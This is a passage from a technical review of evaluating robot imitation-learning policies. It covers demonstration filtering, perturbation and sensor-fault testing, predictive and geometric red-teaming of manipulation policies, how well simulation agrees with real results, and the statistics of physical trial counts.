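The last factor is the gradient of the training loss on the recorded step, which shows how that step changes the policy's parameters. H is the curvature of the total loss and accounts for how strongly the other data constrain the parameters. The first factor shows whether the resulting change makes the rollout's action more or less likely. Together, these factors estimate the effect without retraining the policy for every demonstration. For diffusion policies, whose action probabilities are hard to compute, CUPID substitutes a related quantity.

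The software then adds up the influences, counting those from successful rollouts as positive and those from failures as negative. A demonstration scores low if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. On the bookshelf task, removing low-scoring demonstrations raised success from 11 to 21 of 25 rollouts (44% to 84%). When Agia and colleagues used the scores to filter old demonstrations or select new ones for a knot-tying task, success rose by 38% on average. Scoring takes about as much computation as training the policy, plus robot time for the rollouts.

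*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which replaces the influence calculation with a small classifier. The team runs several versions of the policy saved during training, and ten rollouts of each can be enough. The classifier predicts whether a rollout succeeded from the robot's pose at a single moment. To limit overfitting, Demo-SCORE trains a separate classifier on the rollouts from each earlier version and keeps the one that best predicts the outcomes of the last version's rollouts.

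Demo-SCORE trains a classifier on rollouts from a first policy, then uses it to estimate the chance of success at every step of each demonstration. It keeps the demonstrations whose average estimate exceeds the average across those rollouts. Chen and colleagues report success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than without filtering. The method usually needs fewer than 100 rollouts and a second training run, and teams often run some of those rollouts anyway to evaluate the first policy.

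Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures from the first policy. In another of Agia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle by sliding it or by lifting it into position first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The first policy slid the bin and failed every time, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to learn from.

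CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. DemInf rated the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding. CUPID had an advantage because its rollouts used the altered bin. Rollouts with the original bin would not have shown that sliding was about to become unreliable.

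### When filtering helps

Sojib and colleagues compared three of the methods by removing half the demonstrations and training diffusion policies on the rest. The Layman2 recordings come from 15 non-experts, who took longer and made more trial-and-error movements than the robomimic operators. "Human labels" means the researchers kept the demonstrations with the highest skill ratings. The figures are average success rates over three training runs.

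| Dataset, task and policy input | All data | Human labels | DemInf | CUPID | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic can, exact state | 91% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Robomimic nut, exact state | 87% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Layman2 can, exact state | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Layman2 nut, exact state | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |
| Robomimic can, images | 97% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
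| Robomimic nut, images | 87% | 90% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Layman2 can, images | 5% | 27% | 21% | 19% | 21% |
| Layman2 nut, images | 21% | 29% | 28% | 8% | 34% |

Filtering by W raised average success on Layman2 from 25% to 55%, but on robomimic only from about 91% to 94%. Filtering seems most useful when many demonstrations are poor. In another test, five older adults each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations to teach π0.5 to open a microwave. Filtering to keep 60% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. However, each version ran only 20 times, and for one person successes rose from two to three.

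In Sojib and colleagues' comparison, CUPID did worse on average than no filtering, although Agia and colleagues had reported large gains from it. This may be partly because Sojib and colleagues always removed half the data. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstrations from robomimic's nut task reduced success, while about 15% of the data was enough for the simple task of lifting a cube. These results don't show which method is best in general.

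Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on the task of putting a pen in a cup, using 60 demonstrations, half of which operators had deliberately performed poorly. A policy trained on the half that DemInf rated higher did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on all 60. The poor demonstrations probably still helped the network learn to interpret the images.

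The best selection of demonstrations can also depend on the learner. On robomimic's nut task, adding the weaker operators' recordings hurt plain behaviour cloning but helped behaviour cloning with memory. But some flaws seem to harm many learners. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on data that CUPID had selected for a smaller diffusion policy, π0 also improved at tying the knot and tucking the bin.

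Filtering can remove the recordings that show a robot how to recover when something goes wrong. A demonstration in which the can slips and the operator picks it up again is longer and less predictable than a clean run, so it may rank low on duration, path length and DemInf. Filtering can also unbalance the factor table. In the example with 200 demonstrations, suppose all of B's recordings are longer than all of A's. Removing the longest half then leaves 80 recordings from A and 20 from B, and possibly no evening recordings. Ranking demonstrations within each cell would prevent this, and the team should redo the factor tables after any filtering. Both precautions are based on reasoning rather than test results.

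The most informative way to test a filter is to compare three policies, trained on all the data, on the filtered data, and on a random selection the same size as the filtered data. The policy trained on filtered data should outperform the one trained on the random selection if the filter works better than chance, and outperform the one trained on all the data if removing demonstrations was worthwhile. Hejna and colleagues used this design on physical robots. Starting some rollouts with the hand or the object displaced should also show whether filtering has removed useful examples of recovery, though this addition is untested.

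### Repairing actions instead of deleting recordings

Deleting a demonstration discards its good parts along with the bad. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) keeps every demonstration but lets training adjust the actions. The method treats every action within a radius Δ of a recorded action as one the person might have meant. It then looks for a policy that acts consistently while staying within these ranges. If several people steer toward a can with slightly different sideways wobbles, the policy can learn one straight approach.

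The method needs only the original recordings. Sagheb and Losey tested it with artificial noise and with data from 20 people, including an air-hockey task on a physical robot. They report that it generally did better than existing methods that also learn only from recordings. They prove that a larger Δ produces simpler policies that may differ more from what people showed, so they recommend a small Δ for experts and a larger one for beginners.

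The method assumes that all the teachers intend to show the same behaviour. If they don't, it could erase a meaningful difference. In the earlier example, some teachers carry the can 10 cm to the left of the bottle and others 10 cm to the right. With a Δ of 3 cm, no position is within range of both paths, but if Δ is 10 cm, the centre of the bottle is within range of both, so the simplest consistent policy could hit the bottle.

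The method is more likely to erase smaller differences between actions. An operator might carry full cups at 0.10 m/s and empty ones at 0.16 m/s. With a Δ of 0.03 m/s, a single speed of 0.13 m/s fits both, and the full cups may spill. These examples are inferred from how the method works, not from measured failures. Before choosing Δ, a team should list the smallest differences between actions that matter for the task and keep Δ below half of each.

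### Failures that leave no trace in the recordings

Even a thorough audit of the demonstrations can't reveal faults or changes that come later, such as a camera that freezes or is remounted at a different angle, or a new bin with its weight in a different place. A factor table can show that all the recordings used one camera position, but not how far the camera could move before the policy fails.

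An audit of the demonstrations examines the demonstrator's actions, not the policy's, so it can't show whether the policy will recover from its own small errors or merely copy its previous action. If operators relied on a sound or something outside the camera's view, the audit may reveal unexplained differences between their actions, but it won't identify the cue. If the cue never changed during recording, those differences won't appear either.

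## Testing the trained policy under deliberate changes

A team has to run the trained policy to find out how far a camera may move before the robot starts missing the can. A perturbation test changes a condition by a measured amount and compares the policy's success rate with its rate under nominal conditions.

### Planning the tests

A team can plan such tests in six steps:

1. List the conditions that may change in use. The audit of the demonstrations supplies some of them. A visit to the workplace supplies others, such as a window beside the table.
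2. Choose severity levels in physical units, such as lux, degrees or milliseconds.
3. Confirm that the task is still solvable at each level.
4. Fix a set of starting states and use it in every condition.
5. Run the nominal condition, then change one factor at a time.
6. Test combinations of changes.

The team should base the severity levels on conditions where the robot will work. For example, it could log the light level at the table for a week, test the policy at the lowest value recorded, and then test at half that value to see how much margin remains.

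Step 3 matters because some changes make a task impossible for any policy. In the simulated benchmark *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) set the limits separately for each task. The object the robot handles may shrink or grow by up to 25% in a basketball task but by only 5% in a hockey task. They also made sure the program generating the demonstrations still worked after each resizing. On a physical robot, an operator can attempt the task under the changed condition while watching only the policy's camera images. If the operator can't find the can in the dark, the policy's failure there reveals little about its training.

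Fixed starting states keep the effect of the can's position from being mistaken for an effect of lighting. A can at the edge of the table is harder to reach than one in the middle, so if more of the low-light trials happen to start at the edge, darkness looks more harmful than it is. When both conditions use the same positions, as in Cowling's experiment, the team can compare outcomes at each position.

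### How many combinations to test

Suppose a team picks five factors at three levels each, with the nominal level first:

- room light of 500, 150 or 50 lux
- a scene camera turned by 0°, 3° or 6°
- a table raised by 0, 2 or 4 cm
- 0, 3 or 6 extra objects on the table
- images that arrive 0, 50 or 100 ms late

With five factors at three settings each, changing one factor at a time from the baseline requires 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 conditions, while testing every combination requires 3⁵ = 243. At 20 one-minute rollouts per condition, the first approach takes under four hours of robot time and the second takes 81 hours.

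A pairwise design, which is also used in software testing, is a compromise. It tests every setting of each factor at least once with every setting of every other factor. Five factors with three settings each form 10 pairs, and each pair has 9 combinations of settings, so the design must cover 90 combinations. Each condition covers 10 of them, one from each pair. The smallest design that covers all 90 has 11 conditions, as many as the one-at-a-time test.

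| Design | Conditions | Two-factor combinations covered | Three-factor combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 11 | 50 of 90 | 70 of 270 |
| Pairwise | 11 | 90 of 90 | at most 110 of 270 |
| Every combination | 243 | 90 of 90 | 270 of 270 |

The one-at-a-time test misses all 40 combinations in which two factors differ from nominal. If the policy copes with dim light alone and a turned camera alone but fails when they occur together, this test can't reveal the failure. The pairwise design would include that combination, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when dim light, a turned camera and late images are all present.

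Pairwise results are also harder to interpret, because most conditions change several factors at once. After a failure, the team has to restore the factors one by one to find out which mattered. Severe levels make this worse, because many conditions then fail for several reasons. If each factor leaves 80% of the policy's success rate at its middle level and 50% at its highest, and the losses multiply, an average condition keeps only about a quarter of the nominal success rate. It therefore makes sense to test single factors first and use the results to choose pairwise levels at which the policy still mostly works.

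Studies disagree on how much harder combined changes are than single ones. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation. For 16 pairs, success was within 6% of the rate under the harder change alone. On a physical robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% with that texture and a new background, and 50.0% with that texture and new surrounding objects. They concluded that researchers can study the factors separately.

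Fei and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing two factors at once did more harm than multiplying the separate losses would predict. The difference may come from the training data. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies on scenes in which the factors varied, and in their physical tests they paired the factors that varied most in the demonstrations. Fei and colleagues tested a policy trained on standard LIBERO recordings. A team whose demonstrations all come from one unchanging room has more reason to test combinations.

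In THE COLOSSEUM, applying every change at once cut success rates by at least 75%. The success rate of one policy, PerAct, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%. Training PerAct with all the changes raised that rate by only 21 percentage points, so part of the loss came from scenes that were inherently harder. Changing everything at once shows how a policy performs in extreme conditions, but it doesn't show what to fix.

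### How perturbation benchmarks have grown

Xie and colleagues trained a policy on more than 115,000 human demonstrations and tested it on a real robot, with 12 trials for each new setting. Its success rate was 91.7% in familiar conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting and 80.6% with new surrounding objects, but only 52.8% with new table textures. The robot's head carried the cameras and had pointed in the same direction in all the demonstrations. When it pointed in a new direction, the success rate fell to 45.8%.

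A year later, THE COLOSSEUM covered 20 simulated tasks and 14 factors, including the size, colour, mass and friction of objects. Each model ran the same 25 episodes for each task and factor. Success fell by 30–50% across the factors, and it fell most when extra objects were added, the target object changed colour, or the lighting changed. Lighting did more harm here than on the physical robot, which may be due to the choice of severity levels as well as the camera adjustments that Cowling mentions. A stronger lamp or a smaller camera shift could reverse the ranking of factors in either study.

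*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 tasks, 19 kinds of change, and both one-armed and two-armed robots. The researchers trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 scripted demonstrations per task and ran 200 episodes for each task and change, which parallel simulation completes in under half a day.

ACT's nominal success rate was 29.2% with one arm and 44.5% with two, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29% on both robots but π0.5's by only 8% and 10%. Morgan and colleagues attribute π0.5's smaller drop to its larger vision network and its pretraining on web images. Their averages exclude tasks with nominal success below 10%, so the two-armed result for π0.5 is probably based on few tasks.

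The language tests show how a good robustness score can hide a fault. ACT's success hardly changed when Morgan and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed it, replaced it with random words, or swapped it for another task's instruction. They suspect that ACT ignores the instruction and recognises the task from the scene, the kind of shortcut that Xing and colleagues found in larger policies. A policy that continues with the old task when asked for a different one is not robust. The two-armed π0.5 was too sensitive to wording, and paraphrasing the instruction reduced its success by 64%. A test plan should therefore include both changes that should alter the robot's behaviour and changes that should not.

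Averages can also hide changes that help. A larger banana is easier to scoop, and in Pumacay and colleagues' physical trials, resizing the objects raised success by about 4%. Averaging such a gain with the drop from a harmful change makes the policy look steadier than it is.

### Injecting sensor faults

Neither version of the benchmark injects sensor faults, so a team has to add them itself. The result depends on where in the robot's software the fault enters, because readings of the hand's position usually go to both the policy and the low-level controller. Software between the sensor and the policy can alter the policy's copy while the controller still receives the true value, and software at the controller can do the reverse.

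Suppose the altered copy always places the hand 10 mm too far right.

- If only the policy receives it, the controller still carries out every command accurately. A policy that relied on this reading alone would stop 10 mm too far left, but a wrist camera may let it notice.
- If only the controller receives it and the policy outputs absolute targets, the controller moves the hand until its own reading matches the target. The hand stops 10 mm too far left, and repeating the same target doesn't correct it.
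- If only the controller receives it and adds each commanded increment to its own reading, the error is in both the starting position and the target. It cancels, and the hand moves the right distance.

This fault doesn't affect the increments, but when Cui and colleagues rotated the robot's movements, performance fell more with increments than with absolute targets. Passing a test for one fault therefore doesn't show that a policy can handle another. Cui and colleagues also found that the same random error did far more harm at the controller than at the policy's input, so a policy that passes with errors at its input may still fail with the same errors at the controller.

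To imitate a worn joint sensor, which corrupts both copies, the team has to inject the error before the data split. A wrong unit in the policy's own software corrupts only the policy's copy, and a slow motor driver affects only the execution of commands. The procedure is then:

1. Draw the path of each signal from sensor to motor, and mark where the real fault would enter.
2. Insert the software that alters the signal, and first run it with the fault set to zero. Success and timing should match the nominal condition. Otherwise the test software is itself a perturbation.
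3. Start the fault at defined moments, such as the beginning of the run, just before the grasp and just after it. Suh and colleagues found that a frozen wrist camera did far less harm after the grasp.
4. Reproduce the details of the fault. Some camera drivers may resend a frozen image with a fresh time stamp and others with the old one, and a monitor that checks only time stamps would miss the first kind.
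5. Log the true and the altered signals, and judge success from the true ones. Record contact forces and disturbed objects as well.

Faults introduced at the controller can make an arm move violently, so testers should try them first in simulation, then on the physical arm at low speed with force limits. This procedure is based on reasoning about the signal path, not on a comparison of test methods.

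### Predicting failures from edited images

Even 11 conditions take time to set up on a physical robot. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, a study from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tried to predict the results without running the robot in the changed conditions. Red teaming means searching deliberately for a system's weaknesses. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

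1. It takes camera images from the start of ordinary episodes that were not used in training.
2. An image-editing model changes each one according to a written request, such as adding a black bin at the edge of the mat. It produces four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
3. The policy's own network converts each edited image into internal features. The software measures how far these lie from the features of the most similar training images.
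4. It flags an image as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold.
5. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that it does not flag.

The threshold comes from unedited images. If the policy succeeds in 65% of nominal rollouts and there are 99 unedited images, the threshold is the 65th-lowest distance, so about 35% of ordinary images count as abnormal. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light have distances above the threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. Because the features come from the policy itself, predictions for the same images can differ between policies.

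Majumdar and colleagues compared RoboART's predictions with more than 500 rollouts on a physical arm. They tested a plain diffusion policy and a hybrid that also plans some movements by trajectory optimisation. The roughly 3,000 grasping demonstrations came from a motion planner rather than a person. The twelve conditions included coloured light, coloured table mats, extra objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the height change would have the larger effect.

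The average difference between predicted and measured success was 0.10 for the hybrid policy and 0.19 for the plain one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the method ranks the conditions perfectly by harm, was 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. With 20 rollouts and 100 edited images per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.10, so noise could explain all of the hybrid policy's error but not all of the plain policy's. Majumdar and colleagues, however, describe an error of 0.19 as roughly the noise of 20 rollouts.

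The predictions also helped to choose new training data. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions for the hybrid policy, which were blue light, a blue table and the changed height. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold in these conditions and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which the team had recorded nothing new. The team compared the retrained policy with the original, so some of the gain could come from adding 300 varied demonstrations, however they were chosen. Comparing it with a policy trained on another 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions would show how much the predictions contributed.

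RoboART can find only weaknesses that are visible in the first image. A heavier can looks the same as a light one, and a calibration error leaves the first image unchanged, so the method would predict no loss from either. It also can't detect a camera that freezes halfway through a run. Editing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and the software edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object may not match between them. An unusual image also doesn't necessarily make the policy fail. When the researchers used photographs of the real changed conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were still 0.20 and 0.21, though they had only about 20 photographs per condition. The method seems best suited to deciding which conditions to test first on the robot.

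### Searching for the worst case

The tests so far use changes that someone listed in advance. Software can also search for a change that makes the policy fail. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the shapes of objects.

The software starts with a three-dimensional model of an object that the robot handles well, such as a USB plug. A person or a vision-language model selects some points on the object's surface to move and others to hold still. The software generates many slightly deformed versions, runs the policy on each in simulation, and keeps the versions on which the policy succeeds least often. It then deforms those further and repeats the process. The search uses only the success rates, so it works without access to the policy's network.

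Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the resulting plugs and tested each 40 times on a physical arm. Insertion succeeded in 90% of trials with the original plug but in only 22.5% and 55% with the deformed ones. The corresponding rates in simulation were 96%, 25% and 45%. In a separate grasping test, with 20 trials per shape, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. Training the insertion policy further in simulation on each deformed plug raised success on the physical arm to 90% and 82.5%, with little or no loss on the original plug.

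These policies did not learn from human demonstrations, and the insertion policy received positions rather than images, so it could not detect that the plug had changed. The experiment shows that the search method finds real failures, but it does not show how easily changes in shape make imitation policies fail.

A search also doesn't show how often the shapes it finds occur in practice. The 22.5% figure is for one of the worst plugs the software could find, not a typical factory plug, so a team should compare any shape it finds with its supplier's tolerances. On 22 household objects, the search cut simulated grasping success by 76.3%, not much more than the 65.1% cut from random deformations of the same surface points. A team without the means to build a search could therefore learn a good deal from random changes within realistic limits.

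The lowest score in a search is partly due to bad luck, because the software picks the minimum of many noisy estimates. New rollouts on the chosen shape give a less biased estimate. The same method could in principle search over lamp positions or camera angles, if the simulator reproduces them well enough.

### Whether simulated results hold on the real robot

Simulation can be used to predict which of several policies is best, which changes hurt a policy most, and how often a policy will succeed. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee accurate success rates, or vice versa. If three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 30% of real trials but 40%, 30% and 10% of simulated ones, the simulated ranking is correct but every simulated rate is at least 20 percentage points too low. If the real rates are 62%, 60% and 58% and the simulated rates are 58%, 60% and 62%, each simulated rate is within four points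 of the real one but the ranking is reversed.

A reversed ranking does little harm when the policies are nearly equal. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes the mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for the size of the mistake. Each policy's score is the largest real difference in performance between it and any policy the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, or zero if there is none. The measure is the average of these scores. Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of trials. If the simulator swaps B and C, the measure is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.03. If it swaps A and B, the measure is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. The ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

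The SIMPLER simulator runs policies trained on real recordings. To make it resemble the real setup, the researchers replayed recorded actions and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded paths. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto them. For six versions of various policies on three kinds of task, the simulator's average rank violation was 0.056, compared with 0.375 when the researchers ranked the same policies by their error on held-back demonstrations. Lower is better, so the simulator was a much better guide than the error developers usually monitor. However, the six included a policy from the very beginning of its training, which is easy to distinguish from a finished one.

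SIMPLER also reproduced some of the policies' sensitivity to visual changes. New patterns on the table lowered real success by 25% and simulated success by 24%, while new plain colours lowered them by 4% and 2%. One policy, Octo-Base, succeeded in 29.3% of simulated attempts with a realistically coloured arm and in none with the simulator's original arm texture. To test whether this sensitivity was specific to the simulator, Li, Hsu and colleagues covered the physical arm in gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base was again more sensitive than another policy trained on the same collection of data.

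A more recent comparison is less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranked five VLAs, including π0.5, in three simulators and on a physical arm, using nine tasks. It varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects, and measured how well simulated and real results agreed for each kind of change. SIMPLER had no results for new objects.

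| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, policies lightly fine-tuned in it | 0.875 | 0.015 |

With only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1, so REALM and VLA-Arena differ by little more than one such swap per kind of change. A random ranking would reach 0.7 for a single kind of change about 12% of the time. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only five real rollouts per task and kind of change. SIMPLER's scenes originally simulated two other robots, which may explain some of its lower score. The table is better evidence for testing a simulator before relying on it than for choosing one of these three.

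A separate check is whether a benchmark ranks the changes by harm in the same order as tests on the physical arm. On the arm, new objects hurt performance most, followed by a new layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena a new layout was the most harmful change by a wide margin. A team that used VLA-Arena to decide what to record next might have focused on layouts when new objects were the bigger problem.

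The fine-tuning in the last row adapts the policies to the simulator's look and physics. Ten simulated demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with real results. With 20, the ranking of changes by how much harm they did matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes such as new wording. The researchers compared these amounts using real results, so another team would need some real trials of its own to find the right amount.

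Pooling results from several tasks can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. For example, two policies might have real success rates of 90% and 80% on an easy task and 20% and 10% on a hard one. If the simulator reports 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one, it ranks the policies wrongly on both. The ordinary correlation across the four pairs of success rates is still 0.96, because the simulator correctly reports much higher success on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of policies trained partly on human recordings, computes its correlations over 16 pairings of method and task, but it measures rank violations within each task, which exposes this kind of error.

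Success rates are harder to predict than rankings. For Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues ran an ACT policy on five physical tasks under seven conditions, with 20 trials each. The simulated rates accounted for about half the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49), and the best-fitting line was

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1 points

A task with a 40% real-world success rate would therefore score about 50% in simulation on average, though individual scores vary widely. The share of its nominal success rate that the policy kept under each change was easier to predict, with an average error of 12.3 points.

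Pumacay and colleagues had earlier reported an average R² of 0.614 between simulated and real results for THE COLOSSEUM. They trained one PerAct policy on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, then compared how the two responded to the same changes. This comparison tests whether a training method has similar weaknesses in simulation and in reality. To learn about a particular policy before its release, a team has to run that same policy in the simulator, as SIMPLER does.

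Video models, a newer kind of simulator, predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned actions, so nobody has to build objects and scenes by hand. But like the policy, they learn from recordings, so their errors may be largest for the rare slips and collisions that a perturbation test is meant to provoke. For example, a video model could show the gripper closing on a can that a real gripper would push away. As with any other simulator, a team should check its policy rankings, its ordering of perturbations by harm, and its success rates against real rollouts.

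With an average error of 12 points, simulation can separate harmless changes from dangerous ones, but it is not accurate enough to approve a borderline result. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of real nominal trials, and simulation predicts that it will keep 85% of that success rate in evening light. If the prediction is off by 12 points, the real success rate in the evening could be about 65% or 88%.

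## Trials on the real robot and the decision to release

If simulation narrows the real success rate to between 65% and 88%, only trials on the physical robot can narrow it further. Each trial takes a person a minute or more, so a team should first work out how many trials it needs to support its claim.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a policy succeeds in every one of n trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this perfect record is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives

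p = 0.05^(1/n)

A policy with a true rate below this value would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The value is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound.

| Trials, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

Failures raise the number of trials needed. To support a success rate of 95%, a team needs 93 trials if one fails and 124 if two fail.

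Even a policy with a true success rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of passing the 59-trial test, which allows no failures. If the team instead plans 124 trials and allows up to two failures, that policy's chance of passing rises to 55%, with the same protection against approving a policy whose true success rate is 95% or below.

The required success rate depends on the workload and the consequences of a failure. A robot that handles 1,000 cans a day with 99% success still fails about ten times a day. That may be acceptable if the robot only has to pick the can up again, but not if a failure leaves broken glass on the floor.

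### What the trials have in common

These numbers rest on the assumption that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, show how easily this assumption can fail. They tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. The 25 trials of each policy are therefore much better evidence about those five arrangements than about any other.

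The laboratory can also change. One of the policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the arrangements. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

Trials on the same day share the light, the camera position and the person who sets out the objects. A common correction divides the number of trials by

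1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same day. With 60 trials over three days and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the trials are worth about 21 independent ones. If all 60 succeed, they support a rate of roughly 87% instead of 95%. Spreading the same 60 trials over ten days lowers the divisor to 1.5 and raises the supported rate to about 93%. Nobody knows ρ in advance, and three days are too few to estimate it well. It is safer to spread the trials over days, operators and robots from the start.

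Testing every policy from the same starting states makes the comparison fairer, but a claim about the whole table needs states that represent the whole table. A team can meet both needs by drawing object positions at random from the intended range once, before testing, and using that list for every policy. If it repeats a few positions many times, it should group the trials by position in the analysis, just as it would group them by day.

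### Keeping the people from influencing the result

Evaluators should define success in writing before the first trial. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated above the table and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Three of them watched, and two called the attempt a failure while one called it a success. They advise having the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and someone else apply them, which exposes gaps in the wording. They also advise against letting the demonstrators run the evaluation, because demonstrators know how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well.

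The most thorough physical trials of this kind come from Toyota Research Institute. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared policies trained on one task with large policies trained on hundreds of tasks. The team ran 50 physical trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, and organised them as follows:

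1. The evaluator sets up one starting state by matching the live camera picture to a transparent overlay of the intended scene.
2. Every policy in the comparison runs once from that state, in random order. The evaluator doesn't know which policy is running.
3. The evaluator resets the scene after each run and moves to a new starting state only when all the policies have had their turn.

If the sun comes out halfway through the afternoon, it affects all the policies about equally. The evaluator also answers yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people then checked the answers for about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases and with the individual answers in 6.3%.

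The team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easier to see. A release trial has a different purpose and should use tasks from the robot's actual work. Blinding is also harder when there is only one candidate. Testers could mix in runs of the previous version, or ask someone who doesn't know the test condition to score the videos.

### When to stop testing

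Suppose a team plans 59 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure and decides to continue to 93, the number that allows one failure. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would pass either test alone at most 5% of the time, but it would pass the combined procedure 7.5% of the time because it has two chances. The team can extend the trials only if it planned for this and used a stricter limit at each stage.

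The same problem affects comparisons between two policies. Running an ordinary significance test after every few trials and stopping when it turns positive produces too many false findings. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that allows a check after every pair of trials. Before testing, the team evaluating the policies sets the accepted probability of a false finding, α, and the maximum number of trials per policy, N. Software then computes, for each number of trials, which pairs of success counts justify stopping.

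It does this by spreading the accepted risk evenly across the pairs of trials. With α = 5% and N = 50, each additional pair may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a false finding. Within that limit, the software makes the stopping region as large as possible. It checks the limit against a grid of cases in which the two policies are equally good, since these are the hardest to tell from a real improvement.

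Snyder and colleagues applied the rule afterwards to recorded trials on physical robots. They set α to 5% and N to 50 for the towel and the spill and 100 for the carrot.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
| Folding a towel, shorter and longer training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Carrot onto a plate, two mixes of scenes | 59% and 68% | None after 100 |
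| Carrot onto a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | None after 100 |

The spill comparison tested one policy in two conditions, so the same method can show whether a changed camera or lamp lowers success. Raising the limit N to 500 delayed the decisions only slightly, to 13 trials for the spill and 23 for the towel, so a high limit adds few trials when the difference in success is large.

An undecided result doesn't show that two policies are equal. An eight-point gap could matter a lot in use, but 100 trials of each policy were too few to establish it. STEP only compares the two policies' success rates, so it can't show by itself that the better one succeeds more than 95% of the time.

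### A worked example with 1,340 attempts

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested how many demonstrations four policies need for the ball-and-basket task used in the darkened-room experiment. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with every smaller set contained in the larger ones. In each block of trials, one trained model ran once from each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. Cowling scored 1,340 attempts in 126 blocks over 17 days.

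The table gives successes out of attempts in the main comparison. The π0.5 row is for models whose training changed the entire action-producing part of the network.

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

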